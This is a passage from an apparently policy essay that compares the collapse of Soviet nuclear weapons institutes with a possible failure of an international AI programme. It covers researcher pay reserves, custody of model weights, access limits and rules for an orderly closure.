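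A state that hired a Soviet warhead designer still had to make the fissile material, whereas a state that obtained a finished AI model would not have to train it. For this reason alone, the small number of known leaks after 1991 is weak evidence that an AI programme could survive a similar crisis with little loss.

Computing power would still limit what the buyer could do. Sixteen chips could serve only a few users at a time, and running thousands of copies of the model at once would take far more. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing, that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train a leading model. That number has probably changed, and some organisations that could not buy enough chips could rent them. A treaty that kept every large cluster under inspection would make that much computing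 power harder to get, but only as long as somebody paid the inspectors.

### Researchers' pay and skills

The highest reported offers to Russian specialists in the 1990s were $60,000 a year. Large AI companies pay their leading researchers far more for lawful work. Researchers in an isolated programme would know what they could earn outside, and many might leave after a few missed salary payments.

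AI researchers with good lawful job offers could pose less risk than the physicists in Snezhinsk, because they would have less reason to sell secrets. But that advantage depends on lawful work being available. If a worldwide ban or a non-compete clause closed their whole field, unpaid researchers would have almost as few options as residents of a closed city, and the only buyer for their skills might be one willing to break the restriction.

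Housing, family ties and the fence also kept Soviet scientists in place. An AI programme might have a weaker hold on its staff. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, but they accept that the researchers need not all move to one site and consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead. Researchers living in ordinary cities would find it easier than a weapons designer in Sarov did to meet a recruiter or move away.

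Tacit knowledge would give some protection, because training a new frontier model takes a team with experience of many failed attempts, and one person who left would carry away only part of that skill. But models already do some of this work. Scher and colleagues note that by late 2025 some large technology companies claimed that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. They argue that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Someone who stole such a model would also get some of the skilled labour, unlike someone who stole a warhead drawing.

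### How a ban could keep old secrets valuable

In open competition, secrets about AI methods lose their value quickly. Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A stolen method that cut computing needs by two-thirds would therefore put a rival about one year ahead. Within a few years, competitors would probably have found the method, or something as good, themselves.

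If a ban on outside research works, nobody outside catches up, so a secret method stays as useful to a thief as it was on the first day. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced computing needs by a factor of about seven, according to the same research. If an isolated programme kept a discovery of that size secret, an outsider who obtained it in the tenth year would still gain the whole factor of seven.

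The same reasoning applies to model weights. After five years of open progress at the historical rate, an outsider could train an equally capable model with 1/243 of the original computing, and would have little reason to steal the old one. If an effective ban had stopped that progress, the outsider would still need the full amount. These are extreme cases, because real bans are imperfect and real trends change, but a ban would keep old weights worth stealing for longer. Similarly, warhead designs from the 1980s were still worth money in the 1990s partly because treaties and export controls kept most countries from developing their own.

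If an isolated programme kept advancing while the outside world stood still, its collapse in year ten would release a much larger advantage than its collapse in year two. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would largely avoid this problem because it would halt progress inside the programme too. Either way, former staff could remain worth recruiting for decades, and plans that cover only current employees would leave them out, as the American programmes left out Russia's retired weapons experts.

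### Cryptocurrency mining at VNIIEF

In a small case at Sarov, insiders misused isolated computers when their institute was no longer in crisis. In February 2018 VNIIEF announced that it had discovered an attempt to use its equipment for cryptocurrency mining, in which computers solve mathematical puzzles to earn digital money. The institute runs some of Russia's most powerful supercomputers on a network with no internet connection, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*.

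Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) reports that Andrey Rybkin received three years in a prison colony, one colleague a suspended sentence of four years, and another a fine of about $7,000. The three had mined cryptocurrency on idle work computers through the institute's local network from May 2017. According to The Moscow Times, they worked mostly at night and continued until September. The two outlets put the damage at roughly $15,600 and $17,700.

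Accounts differ on how the men were caught and which machines they used. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018), an early report, says they had connected a supercomputer to the internet. Meduza's account of the court's findings mentions only unused work computers. The court's version is probably more reliable because it came after the investigation.

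The sums were tiny, and nobody accused the men of taking weapons data. But they used the institute's computers for several months, and the lack of an internet connection could not stop people who already worked inside. Insiders in an AI programme could use idle computer time in the same way to run or retrain a powerful model, and would then only need to take the results off site. VNIIEF said such cases had become frequent at Russian companies with a lot of computing power.

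### Who would pay if the sponsor could not

Rich foreign governments feared what Russia's weapons scientists might do. *A farewell to particles* (2023), an essay looking back on the 1990s, credits the survival of the Russian weapons centres largely to the American presidents of the time. The essay overstates the effect of foreign money, but those presidents had the means and a reason to help.

A sole worldwide AI programme might have no outside government to pay its staff if its sponsors stopped, because the rich countries would all be members. If one of two main sponsors dropped out, the other would have good reason to take over the payroll. If both lost interest, the remaining members might each wait for another to pay.

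Rivals outside an AI programme could pay its staff not to sell their skills, but they might want those skills for themselves. The United States could pay Russian warhead designers fairly safely because it already had the bomb and had little to gain from their secrets. A country that was behind in AI would gain a great deal from the staff of a failing programme, so it would probably rather hire them than pay them to do something else. Under Forethought's plan, for example, China might remain outside the project, and it could fear a leak to others while hoping to benefit from one itself.

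Private donors could also help. George Soros's foundation paid Soviet scientists much faster than any government did. A large AI company could afford to help too, but it would want to recruit the staff, just as a rival state would.

Foreign grants were only meant to last until Russia could pay its own scientists again. A treaty organisation that has dissolved cannot be expected to recover and resume paying its staff. They would need support until a new sponsor took over or the programme closed properly, and the founders would have to arrange that support while they still had money.

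### A pay reserve outside the sponsor's budget

The simplest measure is to put several years' pay for the most important staff in a fund that the sponsor cannot spend. Like the ISTC, the fund could pay people directly, starting when their wages are, say, 30 days late.

The size of the reserve depends partly on how many people it must cover. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI research laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. This is one manager's guess about talent across the whole industry, not about who has access to secrets. If the reserve covered 150 people at $1 million a year each for three years, it would cost $450 million. The table shows the cost for different pay levels and periods, ignoring interest.

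| Pay per person per year | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $90 million | $135 million | $270 million |
| $1 million | $300 million | $450 million | $900 million |
| $5 million | $1.5 billion | $2.25 billion | $4.5 billion |

Two years is the sensible minimum, since the ISTC took that long to go from announcement to first grants, even with willing funders and the attention of presidents. Wages in Sarov and Snezhinsk were late for roughly six years.

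Even the larger sums look affordable beside the cost of the programme. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends in computing continue, and $450 million is less than 0.05 per cent of that. Covering all of the roughly 5,000 researchers whom Scher and colleagues count at the top AI companies would cost $15 billion over three years, or 1.5 per cent of the cost of that training run.

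One objection to a pay reserve is that a desperate government would take the money. Russian officials ignored several presidential orders to give weapons scientists priority, and a cash reserve would be even more tempting than a budget line. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a company with shareholders around the world, protected by the legal devices that multinational corporations use to make seizure difficult and costly. A pay reserve could use the same devices and hold its money in several countries and currencies. This would probably work against a finance ministry looking for easy savings, but less well against a government that could threaten the trustees or the staff.

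The fund would also need a list of the people it was meant to pay, which would be just as useful to a recruiter. The sponsor could give the trustees a sealed copy and update it every year, though each extra copy would also have to be protected.

The reserve is meant to relieve the pressure of unpaid bills on people who would rather not sell anything, who by most accounts were the majority in Russia. Some critics will point out that $1 million a year cannot outbid a determined state, and they are right. Security staff would have to deal with anyone who wants to sell for other reasons.

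### Agreed custody of the models and computers

The founders of a shared programme could decide in advance who receives the weights and the computers if it ends. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and splitting the key among the founding members so that two-thirds of them must agree to unlock the model. It also proposes giving them all kill switches for the data centres. Forethought designed both measures to keep the United States from seizing the project, but they would also be useful in a break-up.

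With nine founding members, six would have to agree to open the model, so a single government that left could not take the model with it. But if four left and refused to cooperate, the other five could not open it either. That might be safe if the aim is to prevent a leak, although the remaining members would lose something they had spent enormous sums to build. The treaty should say which outcome its members prefer.

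Scher and colleagues list further options, such as placing key equipment in a third country that could confiscate it, or making chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Licences are useful when the sponsor itself is failing because the chips stop if nobody is left to renew them, whereas a bankrupt institute still needs guards to secure its equipment. However, today's chips are not secure enough to resist a capable state, and Scher and colleagues expect the strongest versions of such controls to take years to develop.

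A more basic weakness of splitting the key is that a programme must unlock its model to use it. While the model is running, somebody with enough access to the machines might copy it without needing the key. Splitting the key therefore protects stored models best. A programme in trouble should stop running its most dangerous models early and destroy spare copies, before wages are months late and the staff who know where the copies are have left.

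### Civilian work prepared in advance

The Nuclear Cities Initiative spent about $43,000 per job in its first two years, but AI researchers should be much easier to place. The best comparison is the American computer company that hired programmers in Sarov without government money, because AI researchers, like those programmers, could send their work to distant customers.

Before any crisis, the sponsor could sign agreements with employers, each of which would promise to take a certain number of people for a fixed period. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and materials would remain legal. A fund could pay part of the salaries at first. It should also pay anyone kept out of work by a non-compete clause, who would otherwise suffer for the sponsor's failure.

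Staff would need documents they could show an employer, which Soviet scientists applying for American visas often lacked. An AI programme could write an unclassified reference for each employee every year and leave copies with a trustee.

Civilian AI work may be very close to the forbidden kind. A researcher who makes a drug-discovery model train faster might also have found a way to do the same for a general model. The disputed case of Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran is a warning, because the explosives skills that produce nanodiamonds can also help with a weapon. Jobs applying existing models in areas such as hospitals or weather forecasting would be safer than jobs developing new training methods, but many of the best researchers would find them dull.

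### Pay for guards and system administrators

An AI programme that protected only its 150 best researchers could leave its models exposed to theft, like the enriched uranium at the Moscow institute that could not afford a guard. A system administrator, or a technician who replaces faulty drives, may be able to copy a model while knowing very little about how to design one.

If 1,000 guards, technicians and administrators each earn $100,000 a year, paying them for three years would cost $300 million and bring the total reserve to $750 million.

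Pay would not be enough, as the miners at VNIIEF showed, and limiting the number of people with access could do more to prevent sales. Suppose the 150 researchers and the 1,000 other staff could all copy the weights, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of selling a copy over some period. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one sale would be about 68 per cent. Better pay that halved each person's chance would lower this to 44 per cent. Limiting access to 150 people, with no change in anyone's willingness to sell, would lower it to 14 per cent. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but limiting access would lower the risk more than better pay over a wide range of values.

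Access limits have drawbacks too. They slow the work down, and they depend on alarms, logs and colleagues who check one another. These safeguards tend to weaken when money is short. A rule that two people must approve every copy is useless if one of them has left to find paid work. The programme would therefore need both measures, and the pay of the people who run the controls should be among the last things it cuts.

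### Rules for an orderly closure

The founders could also agree on a sequence of steps that begins automatically after events such as two months of unpaid wages or the departure of a member that supplies more than a third of the budget. The programme would stop new training, move its most capable models into locked storage, count and reduce the copies, and start payments from the reserve. Members would then have a fixed time, perhaps a year, to find a new sponsor before the final decision on whether to transfer or delete the models. These figures are only examples, although a year's notice would match the draft by Scher and colleagues and be twice what the ISTC agreement required.

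Fixed triggers would spare officials having to admit that the programme was failing. Russian and American negotiators lost almost two years on nuclear security partly because the Russian side would not admit to a weakness. A similarly proud sponsor might hide late payments for as long as possible, so the trustees should be able to see the payroll themselves.

Rules that only need the sponsor's signature are of little use once the sponsor has broken up. A small group would have to be able to carry out the steps alone, which would give it a great deal of power. A few trustees who can shut down the computers in an emergency could also do so in a political quarrel, or under pressure from one government. Requiring several trustees from different countries to act together would reduce this danger but slow the shutdown.

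A closure plan might also make the programme easier to close. A government that wanted to save money or start its own secret project could cite the plan as assurance that everyone would be looked after. Supporters of a permanent ban would have reason to worry about this. Without a plan, though, the government would be in the position Russia was in during 1998, when it planned large cuts at its design institutes with no other work ready for the people leaving.
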